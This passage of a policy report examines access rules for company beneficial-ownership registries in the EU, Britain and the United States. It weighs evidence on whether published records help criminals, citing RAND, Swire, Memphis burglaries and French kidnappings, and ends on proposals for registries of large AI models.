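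Czechia closed its registry to the public completely on 17 December 2025, until it could put the directive's procedures in place, according to Kyckr. In June 2026, the government sent parliament a bill to give the restriction a firmer legal basis and admit people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists and nonprofits that work on money laundering, as reported in Novinky's *Do evidence skutečných majitelů firem bude možné nahlížet* (2026). Hájková writes in *Stát omezí přístup do evidence skutečných majitelů firem* that a part of the bill meant to fight corruption had quietly disappeared. Abbott Pugh found no new step in eleven states, including Czechia.

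In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's open registry of beneficial owners to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Under the new rules, a group in the same position would need a certificate before it could consult the registry.

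Anyone can still search Estonia's business registry, by company or by person, because the country missed a July deadline. *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet admitted this on 19 November.

The model is also spreading beyond the EU. In November 2026 Guernsey, a British Crown dependency, announced that journalists and campaigners would be able to apply to see its ownership registry, according to the Guernsey Press' *P&R agrees move for more transparency about owners* (2026).

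### Which failures come from the idea

Poor administration caused many of the problems that critics of legitimate-interest access cite. Transparency International EU itself writes that compulsory identification, fees and one-by-one downloads were already widespread before the court's ruling, when the public had a right to see the data.

Some identity checking is unavoidable, because staff cannot confirm that an applicant is a journalist without knowing who is applying. But registries need not require a document that only locals have. A journalist from outside the EU usually has no EU electronic identity. France accepted applications without one but required organisations to enter a SIREN number, which only bodies incorporated in France have. Spain's electronic login did not work. Under the directive's preamble, states should offer enough ways to prove identity that nobody is disadvantaged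 by nationality or residence, so these barriers are administrative failures.

Fees also depend on how countries administer access. Six of the 14 countries in the 2025 test charged nothing, and the 2018 rules had allowed open registries to charge too. Small fees add up for anyone searching for patterns. Looking up 1,000 companies would cost €1,650 before VAT in Germany and €5,000 in Luxembourg or Malta. Finland charges €7 for a single request and €200 for a general access agreement. Transparency International says that Finland's prices could be prohibitive, though if the agreement covers unlimited searches, it is cheaper than single requests for anyone making at least 29.

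Limiting users to one company per request does more damage to investigations. Most of the 14 countries required a separate request for each company, while France and Spain gave approved users the whole registry. Someone who must name a company in advance cannot look up a suspicious person's companies, as anyone in Estonia still can. Most states chose to restrict journalists this way, and the directive removes the restriction by excusing journalists from showing a link to each company. For business partners, the restriction follows from their legitimate interest, which covers only the company in the deal.

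Case-by-case refusals have different causes. The Irish rule is badly designed because it admits reporters only after a court has convicted someone or when they already know where the assets are. Another government could drop that rule. The Hungarian refusal points to a problem that is harder to fix. Officials there had a flexible law and chose to read it narrowly. The Commission had warned the EU court about this kind of arbitrary decision. If a procedure asks applicants for reasons, someone has to judge them. The directive narrows that judgment for journalists and civil society organisations, but officials can still refuse over a "reasonable concern" about how an applicant will use the data.

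Delays are mostly administrative too. Sweden gave access at once, which shows that vetting can be quick. Only poor administration or a lack of staff explains Germany's failure to reply. But an open registry needs no application, so legitimate-interest access will always be somewhat slower.

Requiring a legitimate interest shuts out people who would discover a problem only by browsing. A neighbour of Mary's driver might spot the false entry in an open registry. She can apply for access under the directive, but she has no reason to do so until she has seen the entry. Better forms and faster staff would not fix this.

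Owners may also behave differently when only approved people can look. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg set up its registry, company closures there outnumbered openings for the first time in the country's history, according to Transparency International EU. Owners may have been leaving to avoid publicity, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic.

### What vetting protects

The staff of an open registry may not know who reads it. A thief could look up Larkfield's data centre in one without leaving a trace, whereas legitimate-interest access would force him to identify himself or use a false identity. A gang looking for a rich owner to kidnap would face the same obstacle, and if it lied to get access, police would have a record to investigate. Staff can also revoke a certificate, and other countries' registries can act on that decision.

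The same record puts searchers at risk. It shows which journalists are looking into which owners, so a hacker or a corrupt official could reveal the searchers' names, which the directive keeps from owners. Open access without registration avoids this risk because it collects no names.

Vetting also limits copying, which worried the EU court because nobody can take data back once strangers have it. Screening companies may use the data only in products for authorities and for businesses with legal duties to check customers. Limiting searches to one company at a time slows down anyone who wants to copy the whole registry, but it also slows down investigators. The directive therefore lets journalists and civil society organisations search widely, and limits most other people to the companies with which they have a connection. Little besides the risk of losing the certificate would stop an approved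 journalist from copying a great deal of data.

Owners who have done nothing wrong benefit most. Under open access, a former partner or a salesman could look up their companies out of curiosity. Now most such people have no valid reason for access. Some privacy lawyers think the new rules still let in too many people. Mishcon de Reya wrote to EU institutions in 2024 to question the legality of the process that produced such wide access.

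Owners in danger now also have stronger protection. The 2018 rules allowed states to exempt them, but the European Union's *Exceptions to the access rules to beneficial ownership registers* (2024) requires states to do so when access would create a disproportionate risk of kidnapping, blackmail, harassment or similar harm. Officials must still examine each case in detail, and states that grant exemptions must publish yearly figures on how many they granted and why.

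## An open ownership registry in Britain and a closed one in the United States

Britain lets anyone read its registry of company owners. The 2022 EU ruling does not bind Britain, which had already left the EU. The United States passed a law in 2021 to create a registry closed to the public, and has since exempted almost every company from filing. Both countries asked companies for similar information about their owners, so comparing them gives some idea of what publication adds.

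### What the British registry shows

Companies House, the agency that registers British companies, lists their owners as "people with significant control". The term covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its directors, or otherwise controls it. The company files each person's name, nationality, country of residence, birth date, home address, a second address for official letters, and type of control. It gives the size of a stake only as a band, such as 50% to 75%.

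Companies House publishes all of this except the home address and the day of birth. It shares those two details only with credit reference agencies and certain public authorities, such as the police, according to its guidance (Companies House, 2026).

If the minister's company A had been British, it would have had to look past companies B and C, which are foreign and file nothing in Britain, and name Mary herself. The reporter could have found her with one free search, without registering or identifying herself. She could then have searched for Mary's name to find Mary's other British companies. Anyone can also download the whole registry as a single file and look for patterns, such as one person who supposedly controls hundreds of unrelated companies. Few of the EU registries that Transparency International tested allowed this.

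The 25% threshold leaves a gap. If four siblings each own a quarter of a company, none holds more than 25%, and the company may truthfully report that it has no person with significant control.

### Protection for owners at risk

The UK government accepted in a 2016 impact assessment that people at serious risk of violence or intimidation have legitimate reasons to stay out of public view. It wanted to protect them without weakening the registry as a defence against the criminal misuse of companies, so it chose to publish owners by default and hide individual entries on application.

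Companies House's *Protecting your details* (2019) describes two kinds of protection that owners can ask for. The first withholds their home address from credit reference agencies. The second hides their identity as an owner from the public, though the police can still see the name. The public entry then shows that the company has an owner whose details are protected.

Applicants for identity protection must reasonably believe that publication would put them, or someone they live with, at serious risk of violence or intimidation. The risk must come from the company's activities, or from a personal characteristic that becomes dangerous when people connect it with the company. Companies House's examples include people targeted by activists, holders of licences for animal experiments, and people active in the defence industry. An owner of an AI developer who had received threats over its work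 would seem to qualify.

An owner who fears criminals only because he is rich fits these examples less well, although that was close to WM's complaint in Luxembourg. The British test also leaves out fraud, which the EU's first rules accepted as grounds for exemption.

The free download weakens the protection for owners who apply late, because people may already have copied their details, a problem the EU court raised. The scheme works best for owners who know they are in danger before Companies House publishes their names.

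### Offshore buyers after owners had to declare

The registry covered only British companies, so foreign companies could buy British property without declaring their owners in it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Parliament created a second public registry for them. A foreign company must now declare its beneficial owners to Companies House before the land registry will record it as the buyer of a property.

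Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025), in *The End of Londongrad*, studied whether this changed who bought property. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a law should affect strongly with the change in a group that it should affect less. The first group was companies registered in tax havens, where secrecy is a large part of what customers pay for, and the second was companies registered in other foreign countries.

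Suppose, as an invented example, that companies from tax havens bought 100 properties a month before the law and 60 afterwards, while those from other countries bought 50 before and 45 afterwards. Purchases fell by 40% in the first group and 10% in the second. The method treats the 10% as the decline that would have happened anyway and attributes the other 30 percentage points to the law. This is valid only if purchases by both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the law.

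Collin and colleagues found that new purchases by companies from tax havens fell relative to the comparison group. Sanctions could also explain the fall, because Britain imposed them on wealthy Russians in the same year and Russians favour particular havens. But the decline remained when the researchers removed those havens from the data. They found no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies instead, and no strong effect on prices.

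An earlier version of the study, also called *The end of Londongrad*, found that purchases fell substantially once the government announced the policy. Buyers seem to have reacted to the prospect of exposure before the registry had any entries. But the announcement came close to the invasion, so the timing is less convincing evidence than the later test, which excluded the Russian havens.

The study is good evidence that buyers dislike declaring who they are, but weaker evidence that publication deters them, since the duty to file and the public registry arrived together. A tax evader may fear the tax office more than a newspaper, so a closed registry might have put him off too. Some of the buyers who left may have been law-abiding people who wanted privacy. The study counts purchases, which are only a rough guide to how much dirty money stayed away.

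### What outsiders found in the entries

Some owners remained hidden, which Collin and colleagues blame on incomplete implementation. Other outsiders have used the published entries to measure how much ownership is still hidden. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, compared property held by offshore companies with the owners they had declared. It found that trusts that failed to declare the true owner held more than a fifth of the properties. The group put the results on a public map and published its method so that others could challenge it.

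A similar study by the London School of Economics reached a more favourable conclusion. Its *Offshore Structuring Briefing 2026* (2026) identified a named owner for 52% of the properties analysed once the registration rules applied, and says such registries can succeed. Some owners of the remaining 48% may also have complied with the law, since a company with many small shareholders may have nobody above the ownership threshold, and the rules treat trusts differently.

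Trusts are a long-standing weakness in British ownership data. Transparency International UK points out that when a trust owns land directly, a reader will probably see only the trustee, not the person who benefits. Britain has partly addressed this with tiered access. Since 31 August 2025 outsiders have been able to ask for information about a trust behind an overseas company, according to Companies House's *Apply to protect your details on the register of overseas entities*. Trust members who are children or who lack mental capacity can have their details protected without proof of danger.

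Public use has therefore made errors easier to find in Britain but has done less to correct them. For most of the registry's life, Companies House accepted what companies filed, and staff had little power to question a doubtful entry until Parliament passed a new law in 2023, seven years after the entries became public. Tax Policy Associates likewise blames the government's failure to enforce its own rules. A neighbour who recognises Mary's driver in an entry can report it, but the entry will be corrected only if an official has the power and staff to act.

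Even so, the errors in the British registry are known and have been quantified. If only officials could read a registry, outsiders would have to trust them about how many entries were false.

### The registry Congress designed

The Corporate Transparency Act became law in the United States on 1 January 2021. It required companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Under the U.S. Code's *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*, an owner is anyone who has substantial control of a company or holds at least 25% of it. The company in the earlier example would therefore have to report all four siblings. People who only stand in for somebody else do not count as owners, so naming Mary's driver would not satisfy the law.

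| Field | Britain | United States, under the original rules |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Public | Filed, closed to the public |
| Birth date | Month and year public | Full date filed, closed to the public |
| Address | Home address hidden, second address public | Home or business address filed, closed to the public |
| Nationality | Public | Not filed |
| Size of stake | Public, as a band | Not filed |
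| Number of a passport or other identity document | Not public | Filed, closed to the public |

The act exempts 23 kinds of organisation. Most, such as banks, insurers and companies listed on a stock exchange, already answer to a regulator. One exemption covers any company with more than 20 full-time employees in the country, more than $5 million in yearly receipts and a physical office there. Shell companies have no staff, so the act still covered them, along with a vast number of small businesses with nothing to hide.

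Congress tightly restricted who could read ownership reports. The reports are confidential, and officials and bank employees who receive them may not pass them on except as the regulation allows, according to eCFR's *Availability of beneficial ownership information reported under this part*. FinCEN could disclose an entry to only six categories of requester, according to Wolters Kluwer's *FinCEN issues final rule on access to the beneficial ownership information*. These included federal agencies; state, local, tribal and foreign governments; and financial institutions, according to TSCPA's *FinCEN Issues Final Rule Regarding Access to Beneficial Ownership Information* (2023). State and local police also needed a court's authorisation, and journalists and campaigners had no access.

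Congress set heavier maximum penalties for leaking ownership information than for lying about it, which shows how much it worried about leaks. A person who deliberately filed false information risked up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Someone who leaked or misused an entry risked up to five years and $250,000, or ten years and $500,000 in more serious cases.

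### From 32 million companies to 20,000

FinCEN's filing rules took effect on 1 January 2024 and gave existing companies a year to comply. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the law across the country. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 23 January 2025, but a second Texas judge had already issued another, which lasted until 18 February. Judges in Alabama and Michigan also ruled for the businesses that sued there, but those rulings did not stop the law elsewhere. The challengers argued, among other things, that Congress had no power to demand this information.

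Courts had already lifted the last nationwide order blocking the act when the Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would stop enforcing it against US citizens and companies. An interim rule on 26 March made this official. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) explains that most affected companies were small and legitimate, and that a January order from President Trump had told agencies to cut the cost of regulation. Banks would still ask business customers who owned them when they opened an account. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to file, because the Treasury considered them a greater risk, but they no longer had to name American owners.

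The Treasury acknowledged some of the rule's drawbacks for investigators. Its 2022 risk assessments had described the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness in the country's defences against money laundering. Bank checks do not completely fill the gap, because they record who owns a company when it opens an account and may miss who owned it when it was formed.

FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The original rules covered about 32 million companies, and about 20,000, or roughly one in 1,600, remain covered, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The bureau also said it would delete the data Americans had already reported. It plans to do this only once and will not remove American data that companies file after 10 February 2027.

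GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) that FinCEN should have delayed the rule by 60 days and that the exception it relied on did not apply. A delay would have changed little for the companies the rule excused, because the interim rule had already excused them for more than a year.

On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon. They argue that the government cannot "repeal a law by rulemaking" (Singh 2026, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*). They also argue that the planned deletion breaks federal record-keeping rules, and want the court to stop it while the case continues. It is unclear whether FinCEN has begun the deletion (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). The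 lawsuit has not changed what companies must file. The Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the act itself (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*).

### Whether secrecy made the registry easier to abandon

The burden on small firms explains the American registry's fall at least as well as the idea that the public did not miss a registry it had never seen. FinCEN had estimated that the labour for first filings would cost $21.7 billion in the first year, or nearly $700 for each of the 32 million companies. It had no comparable figure for the benefits, and in 2025 it called its earlier estimates of their value "partially speculative".

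The government kept the reporting duty for foreign companies after dropping it for American ones, although both groups' entries were equally closed to the public. Secrecy therefore cannot explain the different treatment, but the number of firms in each group can, as can the fact that the owners who complained were American voters.

But the burden alone did not force the Treasury to end the registry. Britain has required small firms to name their owners since 2016. Its companies report to an agency they already deal with every year, whereas American owners had to learn about a new federal form with criminal penalties attached. The act let the Treasury exempt particular classes of company, so officials could have excused only groups that posed little risk, but they exempted every domestic company.

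The court cases explain the registry's delay better than its outcome, since the Treasury stopped enforcement twelve days after the last nationwide order against the law ended. But because of them, the deadline for existing companies never arrived while the law was fully in force, so the registry never held the complete data that might have made investigators depend on it. Governments have kept collecting confidential tax returns for generations because officials use them every day.

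Secrecy probably mattered most because it made the decision easier to defend. The act allows an exemption only if the information would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement and security agencies. The heads of the departments concerned agreed that it would not be, and nobody outside government could check this against the entries. No newspaper could point to a minister the registry had exposed. The people who could describe a loss were mostly officials, who are now suing. The Oregon Department of Justice complains in *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) that the change hurts state investigators who trace money.

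The burden on companies is a weaker explanation for the deletion, because companies that had filed had already done the work. FinCEN may reasonably not want to guard the passport numbers of people who no longer have to supply them. Whatever its motive, the closed design makes deletion possible. If a British government shut its registry's website, researchers and businesses would still have their downloaded copies. The EU court saw this permanence as a danger to owners, but it also protects the record from deletion by the government.

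Public access would not have guaranteed the U.S. registry's survival. Luxembourg and the Netherlands suddenly closed their registries to the public, although companies there still had to file. A closed registry can also build outside support without revealing owners' names. FinCEN could have published how often investigators searched the database, how many cases the results helped and how many false entries staff found. Congress and the courts could then have weighed those figures against the $21.7 billion.

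## Evidence on whether public lists help attackers

The EU judges never examined what a kidnapper could learn from the Luxembourg registry that he could not easily find elsewhere. American researchers asked a similar question about government maps and databases after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when federal officials were hurriedly taking information off the internet with little guidance.

### RAND's test

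*Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government's mapping and imagery agency, proposed that officials put each piece of information through a series of filters. They would first check whether it could help someone choose a target, find it or plan an attack on it. Next they would check whether an attacker could get the same information from another source or by going to look. They would consider restricting only information that is both useful to an attacker and hard to find elsewhere, weighing the security they might gain against the loss to everyone else who uses it.

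Almost anyone can find out where a refinery or a dam is, but planning an attack on one takes current details of its layout, power supply and guards' routines. RAND found that little of this information was public. An attacker who lacks a detail can often pick another target or a cruder weapon. RAND made an exception for locations that are neither obvious nor widely known, such as a choke point in a power grid.

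RAND researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out 629 databases that seemed likely to hold sensitive details. RAND's map specialists, working without advice about how attackers plan, thought 493 of them might be useful to an attacker. They then reviewed the databases again with colleagues who had studied attack planning, and the number fell to 36. None of the 36 was essential to an attack, and only four were hard to replace from other sources.

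One entry they checked was for Houchin, an oil platform off California. A federal website gave its distance from the coast and the depth of the water, but so did commercial sea charts and the county's planning department. A scuba-diving magazine had a picture. Sea charts have to mark the platform so that ships do not hit it, so removing the federal page would not have hidden this information.

Agencies had withdrawn 39 of the databases since September 2001, including the four that were useful to attackers and hard to replace. RAND said the withdrawals may have been prudent at the time, but it rated the other 35 as of little or no use to attackers and advised the agencies to reconsider withholding them.

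These figures are expert rankings. RAND did not observe whether attackers used any of the databases, and its researchers could not open two of the final four, which already required passwords. The study also excluded what someone might learn by combining databases, so the count of 36 may be too low.

### When disclosure helps defenders too

RAND's filters treat publication mainly as a security risk that brings other kinds of benefits. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, pointed out that publication can also improve security. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his 2004 article, he proposed comparing how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Each effect can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

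| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

The position of a minefield is a military secret because the soldiers who need to know it can learn it from their commanders. A flaw in popular software is a case for information sharing. Hackers will learn of it from a public warning, but so will thousands of users who need to fix it and can't be reached privately.

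Swire also argued that secrets lose their usefulness at different speeds. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall into it once, but afterwards he and his friends will walk around it. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, a forum for security specialists, Swire explained that computer systems often face many attacks, and that attackers learn from each one and share what they learn.

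Secrecy can protect AI developers more against some attacks than others. A hacker can probe Larkfield's network thousands of times, so details of how it is built may not stay secret for long. A gang trying to break into the building may get only one try, so not knowing the address or the guards' routine is a real obstacle. Larkfield can change the routine if it leaks, but it cannot easily move the building if the address does.

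There is direct evidence that attackers use some kinds of published information. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, published in *Information Systems Research*, compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. But most registry fields are much less directly useful for an attack than a published flaw, which identifies a weakness to exploit.

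### A list of 100 sites

In an invented example, a government plans to publish the addresses of 100 buildings that store expensive chips. Ninety are huge and already on maps, and ten are small and unmarked. A gang has a 1% chance each year of robbing any building whose address it knows. The chance is 0.1% for an unmarked building, because finding it takes weeks of work. Each robbery costs $10 million.

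If the government publishes the list, the expected loss is 100 × 1% × $10 million, or $10 million a year. If it does not, the 90 known buildings still account for $9 million, and the ten unmarked ones add $0.1 million. Publication therefore adds $0.9 million, all from the unmarked buildings. Blaming the list for the whole $10 million would overstate how much it helps attackers by a factor of about eleven.

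The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Loss that the list adds each year |
|---|---|
| None | $0.9 million |
| Only 50 of the buildings are already on maps | $4.5 million |
| An afternoon's search can find the unmarked buildings, so the chance of robbery without the list is 0.8% | $0.2 million |
| One unmarked building holds something whose theft would cost $2 billion | $18.8 million |

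In the last row, publishing a single address causes $18 million of the added loss. The government could avoid nearly all of the added loss by leaving that address out, and the rest by leaving out all ten. The gang might then notice that the list was incomplete, but it would still have to search for the missing addresses itself.

The example assumes that the gang commits more robberies when it knows of more buildings. If it commits the same number regardless of what it knows, the list changes only which buildings it robs.

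### Burglaries in Memphis

Something like this may have happened in Memphis, Tennessee. In December 2008 the city's main newspaper, the Commercial Appeal, put a searchable list of everyone in the state with a permit to carry a handgun on its website. The list gave each person's name, year of birth and postal area, but no street address. The page got about five views a day until February 2009, when a shooting near a shopping centre drew attention to the list and gun-rights groups campaigned against it. It got almost 590,000 views that month.

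The National Rifle Association, the largest gun-rights group, said the newspaper had given burglars "a lighted pathway" to gun owners' homes. The newspaper suggested that burglars would prefer to avoid armed residents.

Acquisti and Tucker (2022), in *Guns, Privacy, and Crime*, used the burst of publicity to test the competing claims. They counted burglaries in 54 postal areas for 15 weeks before it and 15 weeks after. They then divided the areas into thirds by number of permits and compared how burglaries changed in each group, as in the study of London property. Relative to the middle third, burglaries fell by about 1.9 a week, or roughly a fifth, in the areas with the most permits and rose by about 1.4 a week in the areas with the fewest.

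This result supports the newspaper's prediction about gun owners. But if the list caused the change, it moved some burglaries to areas where fewer people were on it. Gun thefts did not rise in the areas with the most permits.

Acquisti and Tucker tested several other explanations. Assaults and shootings, which people are less likely to plan, showed no similar change. Neither did burglaries in Jackson, Mississippi, or St Louis, Missouri, although the researchers had to estimate the number of permits in those cities. High-permit areas had more burglaries to begin with, so an equal percentage fall everywhere would have looked larger there, but the pattern remained when the researchers measured percentage changes. The rise in low-permit areas appeared in every main version of the analysis. The fall in high-permit areas was less certain and could have been due to chance in several versions.

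Nobody knows whether any burglar used the list. The newspaper did not share its visitors' internet addresses, so Acquisti and Tucker had to infer use from the pattern of crimes. They also could not separate the effect of the list from the effect of the publicity. Their study covers one city with many guns over 30 weeks, and the size of the effect would probably differ elsewhere.

The permit list was already legally public. Anyone could get a copy from the state by giving a name and address, though Acquisti and Tucker's request took more than three months. The newspaper removed the delay and the need to give a name. If their explanation is right, easier access to already available information, together with publicity, was enough to change where burglars went. An official deciding whether attackers could already find a registry field should therefore also ask how long it would take them and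 whether they would have to give their names.

### Kidnappings in France

In 2025, gangs in France kidnapped several wealthy people in the cryptocurrency business or their relatives. Cryptocurrency appeals to kidnappers because a victim can transfer a large sum within minutes, without a bank to stop the payment. The Connexion's *Kidnappings prompt company privacy reform* describes one case in which kidnappers cut off a finger of a founder's father, and another in which they took the Swiss founder of a cryptocurrency platform from his home and held him for days.

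A decree that took effect on 25 August 2025 lets company directors, and partners with unlimited liability, ask the registry to hide their home addresses from the public. They can do so at any time without giving a reason, according to Gendarmerie nationale's *L'occultation des données personnelles des dirigeants de société*. CCI Paris Ile-de-France's *Lettre Creda-sociétés n° 2025-14* (2025), a chamber of commerce newsletter, describes the decree as the government's answer to the kidnappings. It adds that the registry's clerk cannot refuse a request and has five working days to act. British owners who want to hide their names, by contrast, need to show a serious risk.

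The evidence that the kidnappers used the registry is weak. In a written question, a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, described attacks on two business partners. Intruders tried to enter one partner's home, but the door was locked and police scared them off. A few days later, intruders got into the other partner's home while his young daughter was there alone, and she hid from them. The member suspected that the intruders had found the addresses in company documents, which anyone could read on several websites.

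Two attacks on partners within days suggest that the intruders knew about the company, but an employee, a customer or someone who had followed the men home could also have known where they lived. The attacks were also break-ins, and they do not show how the gangs in the cryptocurrency cases found their victims.

Kidnappers can also find cryptocurrency founders through interviews, social media posts and customer data that hackers steal and sell. A gang may use a registry only to confirm an address it found elsewhere. The case of the father who lost a finger is especially weak evidence that registries are dangerous, because an entry for his child's company would not normally include the father's address.

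Even so, the decree is easier to defend than the evidence about kidnappers suggests. A home address is what a kidnapper needs, and most readers of a company registry have no use for it. Hiding addresses reduces a danger of unknown size while barely limiting public scrutiny, since the directors' names stay visible.

The decree does disadvantage some people. In June 2026 the national bar council, Conseil national des barreaux (2026), objected that it denies lawyers access to directors' home addresses. The council asked the government to add lawyers to the list of professions with access, and warned that people involved in lawsuits would suffer if registries stopped collecting the addresses altogether. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government called the decree a "first response", and ministries are working on further changes.

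### Accident scenarios for chemical plants

American companies that keep large amounts of dangerous chemicals have to estimate the worst possible accident at each plant, including how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within its reach. This information helps residents and firefighters prepare, but it could also help a terrorist choose the plant where an attack would kill the most people.

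In 1999 the United States decided to keep these scenarios off the internet but let people see them in government reading rooms. RAND researchers found the arrangement still in place in 2004 and cited it as a precedent for limiting how people read sensitive information without denying them access. Readers have to travel to the rooms and cannot browse anonymously from home, which restores the obstacles that the Memphis newspaper had removed.

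Other information about the same plants stayed online. The Environmental Protection Agency published an inventory of the toxic chemicals that industrial plants release. RAND rated the inventory as unlikely to help an attacker and easy to replace, since many other sources described the plants. The federal housing department combined the inventory with census data on a website that showed how many people lived near a plant. RAND considered that website too general to be dangerous. A more detailed version would have given attackers much of the information available only in the reading rooms.

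The restriction was a precaution, so it is not evidence that terrorists had used the scenarios. We also cannot tell whether keeping them offline prevented an attack, because the rule covered the whole country and left no plants with scenarios online for comparison. The burden on the public is easier to describe. Residents have to visit a reading room to learn about the plant next door, and nobody can compare thousands of plants from a computer.

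### Harmless fields that become useful together

The housing department's website was one of many such tools. RAND ranked 70 databases as having some significance for attackers, and about 40% of them were tools for searching, comparing or combining information about sites. Two ordinary lists can reveal something new when they share a field. The housing department's website used location to link a list of chemicals to a count of residents.

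The Memphis newspaper tried to prevent this by removing street addresses, but it left each person's name and postal area, and a reader could have looked the name up in a phone book. French directors face a similar problem. Many self-employed professionals and sole traders work from home, so the published business address reveals the home address that the owner has asked to hide, according to another parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. The rules on hiding addresses also differ between registries, according to the same question.

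Suppose Larkfield's public entry omits the address of its data centre but says that the training run lasted from March to June and drew 30 megawatts. Planning permits show that 12 of the country's 40 data centres can draw that much power, and local news reports show that only five of those 12 had opened by March. A contractor has advertised for technicians to maintain Larkfield's machines in a town that has one of the five. An attacker could combine these four sources to work out the address, although none of them contains it.

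Someone might need two days to find and read the permits, news reports and job adverts for one company, and that slowness used to protect people. An AI system that can search the web could do the same work in minutes for a few dollars. It can read scanned documents and foreign languages, match different spellings of a name, and repeat the search for every company in the registry, which for 50 companies would replace 100 days of human work.

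Faster searching weakens the case for keeping addresses secret but strengthens the case for withholding details that could reveal them. In the earlier example, publishing the addresses of the ten unmarked buildings adds $0.9 million to the expected loss if a gang would need weeks to find them, but only $0.2 million if it could find them in an afternoon. Swire accepted a version of this argument in a discussion on the blog of the security specialist Adam Shostack, saying there is "less reason not to disclose" if attackers need only information that is good enough and can work out the rest themselves. Most readers could have learned nothing about Larkfield's location from its training dates and power use when nobody had time to search the permits, but those details can now lead an attacker to the building.

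Officials can abuse this argument, because almost any field might be a clue to something. RAND said that anyone who wants to withhold information because of what it might reveal in combination should identify how an attacker would use it, not just raise a general worry. For Larkfield, a test team with ordinary AI tools could try to find the building, first with the public copy of the registry and then without it. If the team succeeds both times, withholding the dates would achieve little.

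### Why a lack of known attacks proves little

Few known crimes have been traced to a registry entry. Supporters of open registries can cite this, but such a link would be hard to detect. An open registry may keep no record of its readers, and criminals have little reason to explain how they chose a victim. Researchers could not identify one burglar who had used the Memphis list, even though it had more than a million page views by the end of 2009.

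Another problem is that when attacks are rare, a few years without one are weak evidence that publication is harmless. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of a disastrous attack on a data centre, and publishing a registry would triple it to 3%. The chance of five years in a row without an attack is about 95% without the registry and about 86% with it. Someone who initially thought publication was equally likely to be harmless or to triple the risk should, after five years without an attack, still put the chance that it tripled the risk at about 47%. Changes in common crimes are easier to detect. Acquisti and Tucker could detect a shift because their data contained almost 6,900 burglaries.

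The absence of attacks may also reflect earlier caution. RAND found so little of use to attackers partly because agencies had mostly kept sensitive information offline even before September 2001. The lack of harm from the fields that governments chose to publish is therefore weak evidence that the fields they held back would be safe to publish.

The argument for secrecy is also weak. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article urging publishers to show restraint, says "there can be little doubt" that adversaries are ready to exploit sensitive information, and notes that intelligence services routinely gather material from open sources. That is true, but it doesn't show that any particular registry field helps attackers. Swire adds a reason to be sceptical when officials make such claims. Government agencies face no competition, so they have strong incentives to keep more secret than is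 good for society.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Police who arrest a kidnapper or a chip thief could search his phone and computer for registry pages, and ask him how he found his victim. If they published how often a registry had helped, officials could compare that with how often criminals had relied on social media, stolen data or someone who knew the victim.

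## Registries of AI models in proposals, the EU and China

AI registries are too new for police to have gathered evidence like this, so their designers have had to predict which fields would help an attacker. The most detailed proposals would hide nearly every field from the public. The EU and China publish more, though neither publishes much about how developers build or protect their models.

### A registry for officials

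*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed that governments register models above a threshold slightly beyond GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office, but would keep the weights and data files.

The proposal relied on customers to enforce it. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so buyers would ask developers for proof of registration. A developer that deceived the registry could lose its registration and with it the right to sell the model. Hadfield and colleagues expected well-meaning companies to comply, which would let officials concentrate on those that did not.

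Hadfield and colleagues wanted confidentiality mainly to protect trade secrets. A draft of the EU's AI Act would have made developers enter details of such models in a public database, and they thought it reasonable to shield some commercial details to encourage innovation. They also wanted strong defences against hackers, but did not argue that published entries would help thieves or saboteurs.

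They objected that outsiders could not tell which companies were working on stronger models, and that it was undemocratic for only company insiders to have full information. But their registry would give that information to officials, who would decide how much to share with the public.

### What developers would file

McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out the idea in detail a year later. They proposed requiring an entry for any model that passed 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, or 10^12 parameters in use at a time. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model's weights, and some models use only a fraction of them for each piece of text. A model trained mainly on data about dangerous subjects, such as biological sequences, weapons or hacking, would need an entry at only 10^23 operations.

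| Field | What the developer would file |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address, contacts |
| Model | Name, release date, main uses |
| Openness | Licence, and whether weights, data and code are public |
| Size | Total and active parameters |
| Compute | Operations used, including later rounds of training |
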